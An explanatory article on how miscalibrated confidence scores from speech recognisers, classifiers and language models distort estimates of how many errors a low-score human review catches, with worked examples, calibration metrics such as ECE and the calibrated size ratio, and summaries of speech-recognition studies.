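# Estimating how many failures can be detected when a model's confidence scores are miscalibrated

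## What makes a failure detectable, and what does a confidence score tell us?

Many automated systems give each output a confidence score, usually a number from 0 to 1, that estimates how likely the output is to be correct. Speech recognisers can score each word, image classifiers each label, and language models a whole answer. People who run these systems can rarely check everything, so they check the outputs with low scores. A failure is an output that is wrong, or missing when there should have been one. Checking low scores catches a failure only if it comes with a low score.

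An error won't always have a low confidence score. The Joint Commission's *Speech recognition technology translates to patient risk* (2015), a bulletin from an organisation that accredits US hospitals, describes a diabetic patient whose discharge summary went through speech recognition and then to editors abroad. The summary gave her insulin dose as 80 units instead of 8. A nurse copied the figure, the next hospital administered that dose, and the patient died. The bulletin gives no confidence score, but suppose the recogniser had given "80" a score of 0.96 and the editors checked only words scoring below 0.80. They would not have checked the dose. The sentence also looks normal, because "80" is an ordinary word in a place where a number belongs.

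The cut-off of 0.80 in this example is a review threshold, the score below which a human checks the output. A wrong output that scores above it is a confident error. Such errors are to be expected with spoken numbers, because so many sound alike. In *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions*, NCC MERP, a US council on medication errors, advises prescribers to dictate 50 mg as "fifty milligrams...five zero milligrams" so that nobody mistakes it for fifteen.

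### Failure mode and effects analysis

Long before machine learning, safety analysts dealt with hard-to-notice failures using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for listing the ways a process could go wrong and deciding which to fix first. The US military published a procedure for it in 1949, NASA's contractors had their own versions by the early 1960s, and Ford brought it to car manufacturing in the 1970s. Hospitals use it too. ECRI's *Can We Ensure Medication Safety with the Use of Speech Recognition Software?* suggests considering an FMEA before letting doctors order drugs by voice.

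The analysis lives in a worksheet. In the version from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *QI Essentials Toolkit* (2017), a team writes down each step of the process, what could go wrong there (the failure mode), why it would happen and what harm would follow. The team then gives each failure mode three ratings from 1 to 10:

- **Severity:** how bad the consequences would be.
- **Occurrence:** how likely the failure is to happen.
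- **Detection:** how likely the failure is to go unnoticed if it does happen.

Multiplying them gives the risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

It runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team starts with the failures that have the highest numbers. One row of the toolkit's example covers nurses who bypass the proper procedure at a drug-dispensing machine. It has severity 8, occurrence 7 and detection 5, so the RPN is 280. Theft of narcotics by staff has the maximum severity of 10, but with 5 for each of the other ratings it comes to 250 and ranks lower. (Critics object to multiplying ratings that are really only ranks.)

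The detection rating confuses people, partly because the worksheet column is headed "Likelihood of Detection", yet a 10 means the failure is least likely to be detected. The scale runs this way because the RPN is a product of the ratings and has to rise with danger, so each rating has to rise with danger too. A failure that nobody notices is more dangerous than one that sets off an alarm, so it gets a higher detection rating.

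Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, work through an FMEA for a hospital imaging process that includes a machine-learning model. They give a hardware fault severity 5, occurrence 1 and detection 1, for an RPN of 5. A wrong prediction from an unstable model gets 8, 3 and 10, for an RPN of 240. They warn against reusing these values, which are illustrative. If they had expected a check to catch nearly all the wrong predictions and had rated detection 2, the RPN would have been 48. They allow for a lower detection rating on a second pass if the physicians who read the model's output can be relied on to spot its errors.

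A check's detection rate is the share of all failures that it flags before they do harm. Mercolli and colleagues rate detection on a scale borrowed from radiotherapy, where a 1 means that fewer than one failure in 10,000 goes unnoticed and a 10, the worst rating, means that more than one in five does. Even a check that flags 75% of failures gets a 10. When a check consists of looking at low-scoring outputs, its detection rate depends on how often failures receive low scores.

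### Where confidence scores come from

Most begin as softmax probabilities. A speech recogniser or language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a raw number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those numbers into positive values that add up to 1:

p(token) = exp(raw number of that token) ÷ sum of exp(raw number) over all tokens

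In a vocabulary of only three tokens, the raw numbers might be 4 for "eighty", 2 for "eight" and 1 for "eighteen". Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so "eighty" gets a score of 54.6 ÷ 64.7, or 0.84. This score measures "eighty" only relative to the other tokens. Finding out whether tokens with a score of 0.84 are right 84% of the time requires comparing them with correct transcripts.

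*Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) describes a complication in speech recognition. The softmax probability applies to a single step, but many recognisers use beam search, which extends several candidate transcripts in parallel and picks the one with the best total score. The chosen transcript can therefore include a token that was not the most probable at its step. A token ranked second has a probability of at most 1/2, and one ranked third at most 1/3, so a token may be correct and still have a low score. As a result, the same recogniser can be overconfident about some words and underconfident about others.

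An editor reviews words, but a recogniser scores tokens, and a long drug name may consist of several tokens. Suppose a recogniser outputs "procarbazine", a chemotherapy drug, as "pro", "carb" and "azine", with scores of 0.98, 0.40 and 0.99. We need a way to combine these into one score for the word.

| Rule | Word score | Flagged at a threshold of 0.70? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.99 | No |
| Mean | 0.79 | No |
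| Product | 0.39 | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.40 | Yes |

The choice matters here because the doubtful piece in the middle distinguishes procarbazine from prochlorperazine, a drug for nausea. (ECRI reports an order placed with speech recognition software in which these two drugs were swapped, an error that a pharmacist caught.) But the product falls as words get longer, so a word of ten tokens, each at 0.95, scores only 0.60. Jia and Van hamme use the mean, as does *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR* (2021). Averages over larger units hide even more. In the prescription reader examined in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026), the score is an average over the whole page, so one garbled drug line on an otherwise clean page barely changes it.

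Some methods use the probabilities of all the candidate tokens, not just the most likely one. *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation* (2022), a paper on speech recognition, uses entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the candidates. Two tokens with the same softmax score of 0.5 have different entropies if one has a single likely alternative and the other has a thousand unlikely ones.

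Another approach is to train a separate confidence model. Developers run the recogniser on recordings for which they have correct transcripts, align the two texts, and label each output word right or wrong. A second, usually much smaller, model then learns to predict these labels from data the recogniser produces. Jia and Van hamme's version works on tokens, and its inputs are the token's score and rank, the totals for the tokens before and after it, and the four best scores at that step. The confidence model also outputs a number between 0 and 1. Because the model is trained to predict correctness, this number can more reasonably be called "confidence" than a softmax probability can, at least on speech that resembles the training recordings.

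An operator can also ask a language model for its confidence, and the model will write "90%" or "almost certain". This works without access to token probabilities. Token probabilities also apply to a specific wording, so the model divides its probability between "The dose is 8 units" and "8 units is the dose", even though both make the same claim. Asking for a confidence avoids this problem. But the stated "90%" is itself generated text. No formula ties it to the probability of the answer, and someone has to decide what number a phrase like "almost certain" stands for.

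### Calibration

A confidence score can be judged in two separate ways, however it is produced. The first is calibration, which is how closely the scores match the rate of correct outputs. If the scores are calibrated, 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 are correct.

To check this, analysts sort outputs into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its share of correct outputs. The result is called a reliability table, or a reliability diagram when drawn as a chart. Here is an invented table for 1,000 transcribed words.

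| Score range | Words | Mean score | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 600 | 0.95 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 to 0.89 | 200 | 0.80 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 to 0.69 | 100 | 0.60 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Below 0.50 | 100 | 0.30 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The recogniser is overconfident in the top three rows and underconfident in the last. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number, by averaging the gaps and weighting each by its bin's share of the outputs:

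ECE = sum over bins of (words in bin ÷ all words) × |accuracy − mean score|

For this table, the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.065. Maximum calibration error, a stricter measure, is the largest gap, here 0.10.

An ECE of 0.065 can hide many errors. In the top row, a mean score of 0.95 on 600 words implies 30 wrong words, but there are 60. A gap of five percentage points in accuracy therefore means twice as many errors as the scores imply, in the very group that nobody plans to check. ECE is also a poor guide to these errors because it ignores the sign of each gap, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It changes with the choice of bins, since opposite errors inside one wide bin cancel out. Jia and Van hamme put more weight on the maximum gap because predictions that are already reliable often dominate the average.

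### Discrimination

A second question is whether wrong outputs score lower than right ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. This property is called discrimination, and the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output has a lower score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every wrong output scores below every right one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

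Suppose two wrong words score 0.40 and 0.90, and three right words score 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. Matching each wrong word with each right word gives six pairs. The wrong word at 0.40 scores below all three right words, and the one at 0.90 scores below only one, so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

Confidence scores can have good calibration but poor discrimination. If ten words all have a score of 0.80 and eight of them are correct, calibration is perfect because the score matches the 80% accuracy, and ECE is 0. But every pair of a correct and an incorrect word is tied, so AUROC is 0.5, and an editor can't use the scores to find the two errors.

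If the eight right words now score 0.99 and the two wrong words score 0.95, AUROC is 1. The scores are poorly calibrated, since every word scored 0.95 is wrong, and ECE is about 0.20 with one bin for each score. An editor who checks only the words scored below 0.97 will still catch both errors without checking any right words, but one who takes the scores literally, and sees no reason to check a word with a 95% chance of being right, will miss them.

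### Thresholds, budgets and missing words

Staff time often determines the threshold. The review budget is the share of outputs that people can check. In the reliability table above, a threshold of 0.70 flags the 200 words in the bottom two rows, which requires a review budget of 20%. If editors have time to check only 10%, the threshold has to drop to 0.50, and the 45 wrong words in the third row go unflagged and also count as confident errors.

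If a team fixes the budget and always checks the lowest-scoring 10% of words, only the order of the scores matters. A software update that raised every score slightly but kept the order would leave the same words in the queue. If the team fixes the threshold instead, that update would shrink the queue, and errors that had scored just below the threshold would go unchecked without anyone having decided to let them through.

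For speech, the standard count of failures is word error rate (WER). Software lines up the recogniser's transcript with a correct reference transcript and counts substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word):

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

If the doctor says "give eight units of insulin now" and the transcript reads "give eighty units insulin now", the transcript has one substitution and one deletion in six words, so the WER is 33%. The WER can exceed 100% if there are enough insertions.

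WER weights all words equally, so the lost "of" counts as much as the tenfold overdose. *WER is Unaware* (2025) gives an example from a medical conversation, in which a patient's "been feeling fine" became "it's sitting fine". The error raised the WER, but a clinician judged that the meaning was the same.

Deletions are a more basic problem for confidence scores, because a word that isn't in the transcript has no score. Jia and Van hamme leave deletions out of their experiments for this reason. A missing word can matter a great deal. In one of the Joint Commission's examples, a doctor said that a patient "had no episodes of unconsciousness" on the way to hospital, but the "no" was missing from the transcript. The words on either side of the gap may have had low scores, but no threshold could have flagged the missing word itself.

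## How does miscalibration distort an estimated detection rate?

A team can estimate its detection rate from confidence scores alone, without any correct transcripts. If the scores are calibrated, a word scored 0.80 has a 0.20 chance of being wrong. Adding up these chances over the flagged outputs gives the number of errors the check should catch, and adding them up over all outputs gives the number of errors there should be. For a review threshold t:

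score-implied detection rate = sum of (1 − score) over outputs scoring below t ÷ sum of (1 − score) over all outputs

The true detection rate has the same form, but the real chance of being correct replaces the score. If a(score) is the share of outputs with a given score that are correct, then:

true detection rate = sum of (1 − a(score)) over outputs scoring below t ÷ sum of (1 − a(score)) over all outputs

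Under perfect calibration, a(score) equals the score and the two rates are equal. The score-implied rate can be computed without correct answers, while the true rate requires them for at least a sample of outputs. Neither formula counts words that the recogniser dropped, so a recogniser that drops words catches a smaller share of its failures than either formula gives.

The score-based sums come from software for monitoring classifiers after deployment. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes them as part of an open-source library called NannyML, and *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) works out the theory. The sums estimate recall, the share of cases in a category that a classifier finds. If the category is "wrong outputs" and a low score counts as finding one, recall is the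 detection rate.

Kivimäki and colleagues treat each output as a weighted coin toss, so the sums in the formula are expected numbers of errors. Dividing one expected number by another only approximates the expected ratio, but in their simulations the difference averaged less than 0.001 once a batch had 100 outputs. The bigger problem is that their guarantees require perfect calibration, which they concede never happens in practice. Rare failures also make the estimates less reliable. In an unemployment dataset where 3.4% of cases were positive, a batch of 500 had about 17 positives, and two standard deviations of the error in estimated recall came to 18 percentage points, even though the model was almost perfectly calibrated.

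### A worked example

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs with only three different scores, and the team reviews everything below 0.90.

| Score | Outputs | Flagged? | Errors implied by the score | Real accuracy | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | No | 800 × 0.05 = 40 | 0.85 | 800 × 0.15 = 120 |
| 0.80 | 150 | Yes | 150 × 0.20 = 30 | 0.70 | 150 × 0.30 = 45 |
| 0.50 | 50 | Yes | 50 × 0.50 = 25 | 0.40 | 50 × 0.60 = 30 |
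| All | 1,000 | 200 | 95 | | 195 |

The scores imply 95 errors, of which 30 + 25 = 55 are in the flagged groups, so the estimated detection rate is 55 ÷ 95, or 58%. There are actually 195 errors, and the check flags 75 of them, so the true rate is 75 ÷ 195, or 38%. The team expects the check to miss 40 errors, but it misses 120.

Choosing the 200 outputs to review by score still catches nearly twice as many errors as choosing them at random, which would catch about 20%. But a team that trusted the 58% estimate would wrongly believe that the review catches most errors.

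### Which mistakes cancel out

Overconfidence doesn't distort the detection rate if the real chance of error exceeds what the scores imply by the same factor at every score. Suppose that factor is 1.6. The real accuracies are then 0.92, 0.68 and 0.20, which gives 64 + 48 + 40 = 152 errors. The check flags 88 of them, or 58%, exactly the rate the scores imply. The rate stays the same because, if the real chance of error is k × (1 − score) at every score, k multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels. The team still underestimates the number of failures, since it expected 95.

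In the worked example, the factor varies with the score. Errors are 3 times as common as implied at a score of 0.95, 1.5 times at 0.80 and 1.2 times at 0.50. Most of the unexpected errors are therefore in the group that nobody reviews. The accuracy gap is ten percentage points in every group, which triples the errors where the score implies an error rate of 5% but adds only a fifth where it implies 50%.

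We can work out the size of the bias from two factors, one for each side of the threshold. Each factor is the number of real errors divided by the number the scores imply:

real (caught ÷ missed) = implied (caught ÷ missed) × (factor below t ÷ factor above t)

In the example, the scores imply 55 caught errors and 40 missed ones, a ratio of 1.375. The real number of errors is 75 ÷ 55 = 1.36 times the implied number below the threshold and 120 ÷ 40 = 3 times the implied number above it. Multiplying 1.375 by 1.36 ÷ 3 gives about 0.625, the real ratio of 75 ÷ 120. If the two factors are equal, the score-implied detection rate is right however large they are. If the factor is larger above the threshold, as it is here, the score-implied rate is too high.

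One reason to expect the larger factor above the threshold when a system is overconfident is that large factors are possible only near the top of the confidence scale. No group can have an error rate above 100%, so a score of 0.50, which implies a 50% chance of error, can understate that chance at most twofold. A score of 0.95 can understate it up to twentyfold, and a score of 0.99 up to a hundredfold.

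*MSQA* (2026), a question-answering benchmark that covers many languages and cultures, reports that most of the language models it tested were right only 20% to 50% of the time when their stated confidence was above 90%. Those scores imply an error rate below 10%, but the actual rate was 50% to 80%, at least five times as high. A system that sent only answers scoring below 0.90 for review would miss all of these errors.

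Underconfidence at high scores makes the estimated detection rate too low. If the 800 outputs scored 0.95 are really 98% accurate and the other two groups are calibrated, there are 16 + 30 + 25 = 71 errors. The check flags 55 of them, so the true detection rate is 77%, compared with the 58% implied by the scores. A team relying on the lower figure might add a second check that it hardly needs.

The score-implied rate can also change when the check stays the same. Suppose a software update turns every 0.95 into 0.99 and leaves the other scores alone. The team reviews the same 200 outputs and catches the same 75 errors, but the top group now implies only 8 errors, so the score-implied rate rises to 55 ÷ 63, or 87%. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Auditing the Judge* that with a fixed review budget, only the order of the scores determines which outputs people review. The score-implied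 rate also depends on the scores' numerical values, so it can rise even if the team catches no additional failures. Recalibration would change the estimate in the same way, ideally bringing it closer to the true rate.

### The error rate among released outputs

People who receive unreviewed outputs care less about the share of failures caught than about how often the outputs they get are wrong. That is the residual error rate, and it follows from the detection rate by counting. The number of missed errors is the total number of outputs × the overall error rate × (1 − detection rate). The number of unreviewed outputs is the total × (1 − share reviewed). Dividing the one by the other, the total cancels:

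residual error rate = overall error rate × (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − share reviewed)

In the worked example, the share of outputs released without review that are wrong is 0.195 × (1 − 0.385) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.15. This is three times the share expected from the scores, which is 0.095 × (1 − 0.579) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.05.

A team might learn from complaints or spot checks that the overall error rate is 19.5% and correct only that number. If it keeps the score-implied detection rate of 58%, the formula gives a residual error rate of about 10%, which is still a third too low. The estimated residual error rate can be wrong even when the detection rate is right. In the case where every error probability was 1.6 times the implied one, the 58% was accurate, but the residual error rate was 8% (64 ÷ 800) instead of the implied 5%.

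Gulati and Wunder prove the identity for a setting in which a language model answers questions and a score determines which answers are reviewed. They draw two practical conclusions. First, once the overall error rate and the review budget are fixed, the detection rate determines the residual error rate, so improvements in both count as a single improvement. Second, the same gain in detection lowers the residual error rate more when errors are common. With 20% of outputs reviewed, raising the detection rate by ten percentage points lowers the residual error rate by 2.4 points if 19.5% of all outputs are wrong, but by only 0.25 points if 2% are.

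### Why expected calibration error can't reveal the bias

A small expected calibration error (ECE) does not mean that the score-implied detection rate is close to the true rate. The three systems below give the same scores as in the worked example and use the same threshold of 0.90. All three have a score-implied detection rate of 58% and an ECE of 0.038.

| System | Accuracy at 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 | Errors | Flagged errors | True detection rate |
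|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors understated 1.4 times at every score | 0.93, 0.72, 0.30 | 133 | 77 | 58% |
| Overconfident at 0.95 only | 0.9025, 0.80, 0.50 | 133 | 55 | 41% |
| Underconfident at 0.95 only | 0.9975, 0.80, 0.50 | 57 | 55 | 96% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the absolute size of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so the two systems that are miscalibrated only at 0.95 have the same ECE, although one misses most of its errors and the other misses only two. ECE also doesn't depend on the review threshold, so a gap counts the same on either side of it.

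Third, ECE measures the difference between confidence and accuracy, but the detection rate depends on the factor by which errors are understated. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) makes the same criticism. If accuracy is 0.05 below the score, the error rate is double what the score implies at 0.95 but only about 11% higher at 0.55, yet ECE gives both gaps the same weight per output.

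*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes expected signed calibration error, which averages accuracy minus mean score without taking absolute values, so a negative result means overconfidence. Keeping the sign solves only part of the problem, because overconfidence in one score range can cancel underconfidence in another. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) therefore advises using the signed measure alongside ECE. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids the cancellation by reporting the overconfident and underconfident parts separately.

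None of this distinguishes the first two systems in the table. Both have a signed error of −0.038, made up entirely of overconfidence, but their true detection rates are 58% and 41%. An analyst would also need to know where on the score scale the overconfidence lies and how large it is relative to the implied error rate.

The reliability table for 1,000 transcribed words in the previous section includes both overconfident and underconfident groups. Because the lowest group was underconfident, the signed error of −0.045 is smaller in magnitude than the ECE of 0.065. With a threshold of 0.70, the scores imply that 110 of 180 errors are flagged, or 61%. In fact, 105 of 225 are flagged, or 47%. Below the threshold, one group's overconfidence offset part of the other's underconfidence, so the implied number of errors was close to the actual number. Above the threshold, the scores implied 70 errors,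 but there were 120.

Kivimäki and colleagues trained classifiers on eight real tabular datasets and tested each on data like its training data and on data from a different source. Across these tests, a variant of ECE had a correlation of 0.96 with the error in estimated accuracy, but only 0.20 with the error in estimated recall.

That second number is so poor almost entirely because of one test. On shifted data from ASSISTments, an online tutoring system, the calibration error was 31.9% and the accuracy estimate was off by 31.6 percentage points, but the recall estimate was off by only 0.14. The classifier put nearly all the positive cases on the same side of its threshold, so both sums in the recall formula were too large by almost the same factor. Without this test, the correlation across the remaining results is about 0.85. Calibration error was therefore a fair warning sign in most of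 these datasets, but useless in the one with by far the worst calibration. It was also a poor guide to the size of the error in the recall estimate. On shifted food-stamp data, the calibration error was only 2%, but the recall estimate was off by an average of 3.5 points.

*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) applies the same score-based sums to classifiers that detect three conditions on chest X-rays, with similar results. On images like the training images, the sums gave good estimates of accuracy but considerably worse estimates of recall. Flühmann and colleagues suggest that miscalibration could be the reason. Whatever the reason, reliable estimates of accuracy don't guarantee reliable estimates of the detection rate.

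### The calibrated size ratio

Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose a measure aimed at overconfidence, the calibrated size ratio (CSR). It gives each wrong output a weight that grows with its score:

CSR = sum of 1 ÷ (1 − score) over wrong outputs ÷ number of all outputs

A wrong output with a score of 0.50 adds 2 to the sum, one with 0.95 adds 20 and one with 0.99 adds 100. Under perfect calibration the ratio averages 1, because outputs scored 0.99 are wrong 1 time in 100, which offsets their weight of 100, and likewise at every other score. In general, the ratio is the average, over all outputs, of the factor by which the scores understate the chance of error. If that factor is k for every output, CSR is k.

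In the worked example, the wrong outputs contribute 120 × 20 + 45 × 5 + 30 × 2 = 2,685, and dividing by 1,000 outputs gives a CSR of about 2.7. Martin-Maroto and colleagues interpret this to mean that a calibrated dataset would have to be about 2.7 times as large to produce these errors at these scores.

The three systems have the same ECE, 0.038, but different CSRs. CSR is 1.40 for the system whose scores understate errors by the same factor at every confidence level, 1.76 for the one that is overconfident at 0.95, and 0.24 for the one that is underconfident at 0.95. CSR therefore shows the direction of the miscalibration and gives most weight to the confident errors that a review of low scores can't catch.

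It doesn't measure the bias in the detection rate, though. The system with a CSR of 1.40 has no such bias. A CSR below 1 can also go with an inflated estimate. Keep the scores from the worked example, and suppose the outputs at 0.95 are calibrated while those at 0.80 and 0.50 are really 90% and 80% accurate. There are then 40 + 15 + 10 = 65 errors, of which the check flags 25. The true detection rate is 38%, well below the implied 58%, but CSR is 0.90. (The residual error rate is 5%, just as the scores imply. The detection rate is low here because the flagged outputs contain few errors to catch.)

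A single output can also dominate the ratio. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that for any dataset with at least one error, some assignment of scores keeps ECE below 1 ÷ (number of outputs) while CSR exceeds any chosen value. The proof gives one wrong output a score extremely close to 1. Among 1,000 outputs, one error scored 0.99999 adds 100 to CSR but barely changes the detection rate, because it is only one more missed failure. A huge CSR therefore shows that some scores near 1 can't be trusted, but not that the check misses many failures.

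Because of this sensitivity, CSR needs a margin of error. Its standard deviation under perfect calibration is the square root of the sum of score ÷ (1 − score) over all outputs, divided by the number of outputs. This is 0.13 in the worked example, so a CSR of 2.7 is about 13 standard deviations above 1, which chance can't plausibly explain. Martin-Maroto and colleagues convert this distance into a "risk probability". It is one minus a p-value, so it measures how unusual the result would be for a calibrated system, not the probability that the system is overconfident.

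They tested the measure on simulated data, running each combination of ten score distributions and eight rules for how real accuracy depends on the score 100 times. When real accuracy was half the score, or a random value below it, CSR was more than one standard deviation above 1 in at least 99% of runs, even for the score distribution with the weakest signal. Under the three underconfident rules, CSR exceeded this threshold in at most 3% of runs for the distribution with the strongest signal. In a separate set of 3,000 runs on calibrated data, 9.8% gave a false alarm by exceeding the threshold, fewer than the 15.9% expected under a normal distribution. With 100 outputs, however, 0.7% of runs were more than three standard deviations above 1, about five times the expected share.

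CSR performed worst when most scores were near 0 or 1 and a score of 0.96 meant an accuracy of 0.80, while a score of 0.36 meant 0.20. The true error rate was then five times the implied rate at 0.96 but only 1.25 times at 0.36, the pattern that inflates a detection rate calculated from the scores. CSR crossed one standard deviation in only 68% of these runs and three standard deviations in 30%. Scores very close to 1 make the standard deviation large. On calibrated data, the standard deviation averaged 5.8 for this distribution, against 0.12 for evenly spread scores, so even a CSR of 3 would have looked ordinary. CSR would have the same problem with a recogniser that scores most of its words close to 1.

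CSR and ECE can identify different systems as needing attention. Martin-Maroto and colleagues trained classifiers on fifteen real datasets. A classifier that used phone motion sensors had an ECE of 0.009, which most analysts would call excellent, but a CSR of 3.36, nearly three standard deviations above 1. A classifier that used liver patients' records had an ECE of 0.107, twelve times as high, but a CSR of 0.88, which gives no sign of overconfidence. For handwritten digits, the CSR was 0.35, which suggests underconfidence, but with a standard deviation of 0.69 it could easily be chance.

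To compute CSR, an analyst has to know which outputs were wrong. The analyst can then measure the detection rate directly by counting how many of those outputs scored below the threshold. CSR is more useful before a team has chosen a threshold, as a test of whether high-scoring outputs are reliable enough to leave unreviewed.

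## How many speech recognition errors do confidence scores reveal?

In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) measured the share of errors that confidence scores detected in nine speech recognisers. Flagging low-scoring words caught between 36% and 64% of the errors, depending on the recogniser, but about half of the flagged words were correct.

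Each recogniser transcribed the same 90 English recordings, which were three minutes long and had realistic audio. Software lined up the transcripts with correct ones word by word, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and contractions. Kuhn and colleagues then flagged every word that scored below a threshold. They chose the threshold separately for each of the 810 transcripts, taking the one with the highest F1. This measure combines precision, the share of flagged words that are wrong, with recall:

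F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall here is the measured detection rate, though only for errors that have a score. The table gives averages over each recogniser's transcripts.

| Recogniser | WER | Mean score | Threshold | Precision | Measured detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
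| Deepgram | 12% | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

These results are optimistic, because nobody can find the best threshold for a transcript without knowing which words are wrong. Whisper's best threshold averaged 0.70 but had a standard deviation of 0.22 across transcripts, so any single threshold would have worked poorly for many of them. A team could catch more errors by raising the threshold, but it would also have to check more correct words.

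A check with an AUROC of 0.87 can still be wrong about half the words it flags, because correct words vastly outnumber errors. Suppose 80 words in 1,000 are wrong, and a threshold catches 70% of them while flagging 10% of the correct words. It flags 56 errors and 92 correct words, so its precision is just 38%.

The mean scores also show how far some recognisers' scores understate their errors. SpeechText.AI's mean score of 0.98 implies that 2% of its words are wrong, but its WER is 13%. Google's scores imply 6%, but its WER is 24%. The comparison is rough because WER includes missing words, which have no scores. However, missing words average fewer than 2 in 100 here and probably explain only a small part of these gaps. AssemblyAI's scores imply slightly too many errors, 8% against a WER of 6%.

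Scores that imply roughly the right number of errors don't necessarily reveal more of them. AssemblyAI has the lowest detection rate in the table. Amazon's scores imply only a quarter as many errors as it made, yet they reveal 56% of the errors that have a score. Kuhn and colleagues don't report score-implied detection rates, but others could calculate them from the published transcripts and code.

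A team with limited time for review needs to know how many errors it will find in the words it can check. *Pisets* (Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Whisper-Large-v3 on seven Russian lecture recordings, each 20 to 40 minutes long. Flagging the lowest-scoring 5% or so of words caught 35% of the errors, again not counting missing words, while flagging the same number at random would have caught about 5%.

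They also tried flagging words where Whisper's transcript disagreed with another transcript, either from a second recogniser or from Whisper itself after stretching the audio by a third. Neither method consistently beat Whisper's own confidence scores, though seven recordings are too few to rule out a modest advantage. For combining token scores into a word score, taking the lowest or multiplying them together worked better than averaging them.

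### Do people correct more errors when software highlights them?

Kuhn and colleagues had 36 native German speakers correct three Whisper transcripts of German recordings, with word error rates of 5.5% to 6.3%. Each participant worked once with no words underlined, once with words underlined if their confidence fell below a threshold meant to balance missed errors against false alarms, and once with that threshold set to 0.99. The balanced thresholds ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. About 4% of the words were underlined at those thresholds, compared with 13% to 21% at 0.99.

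Participants had to edit while the recording played and couldn't replay it. They removed 47% of the word errors without highlighting, 48% with the balanced threshold and 45% with the high one. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77).

The balanced highlighting affected where people made corrections. Their odds of changing an error were 2.6 times as high if the software had underlined it. Since the total number of corrections barely changed, the underlining may have drawn attention away from other errors. It's also possible that low-scoring errors were easier to spot. With the 0.99 threshold, underlined errors weren't significantly more likely to be changed, and participants rated the highlighting as less correct and less useful.

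When asked which interface they preferred, 18 participants chose balanced highlighting, 16 chose none, 4 chose the high threshold and 2 had no preference. (The reported counts add up to 40, not 36.) Of the 16 people who commented on the highlighting, 10 found it irritating and 7 said they had started to ignore it.

The result applies most directly to live captioning. An editor with time to replay doubtful passages might benefit more from the underlining. However, Kuhn and colleagues cite a 2006 study of voicemail transcripts by Burke, Amento and Isenhour, in which highlighting made corrections only slightly more accurate and no faster.

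### Confident errors in noisy speech

On clear recordings, confidence scores can look well calibrated. Jia and Van hamme measured an ECE of only 0.017 for a recogniser's softmax word scores on clean audiobooks, although the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any score range was 0.18. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) examines the effect of increasing noise.

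Huo and colleagues mixed 400 recorded sentences with artificial noise that had the rhythm and pitch range of speech but no words, then transcribed the results with a medium-sized English version of Whisper. The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from +10 to −18 decibels (dB). At 0 dB, the speech and the noise have equal power, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times as much power as the speech. They counted a token as overconfident if it was wrong but scored at least 0.7, so a review that checked only tokens scoring below 0.70 would miss these errors.

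| Signal-to-noise ratio | Confident errors, share of all tokens | After selective scaling | ECE | After selective scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 5.0% | 3.9% | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| 0 to 5 dB | 5.0% | 3.9% | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| −5 to 0 dB | 5.1% | 3.8% | 0.038 | 0.076 |
| −10 to −5 dB | 8.1% | 5.4% | 0.057 | 0.052 |
| −15 to −10 dB | 12.7% | 7.6% | 0.112 | 0.061 |
| −18 to −15 dB | 22.4% | 10.2% | 0.240 | 0.135 |

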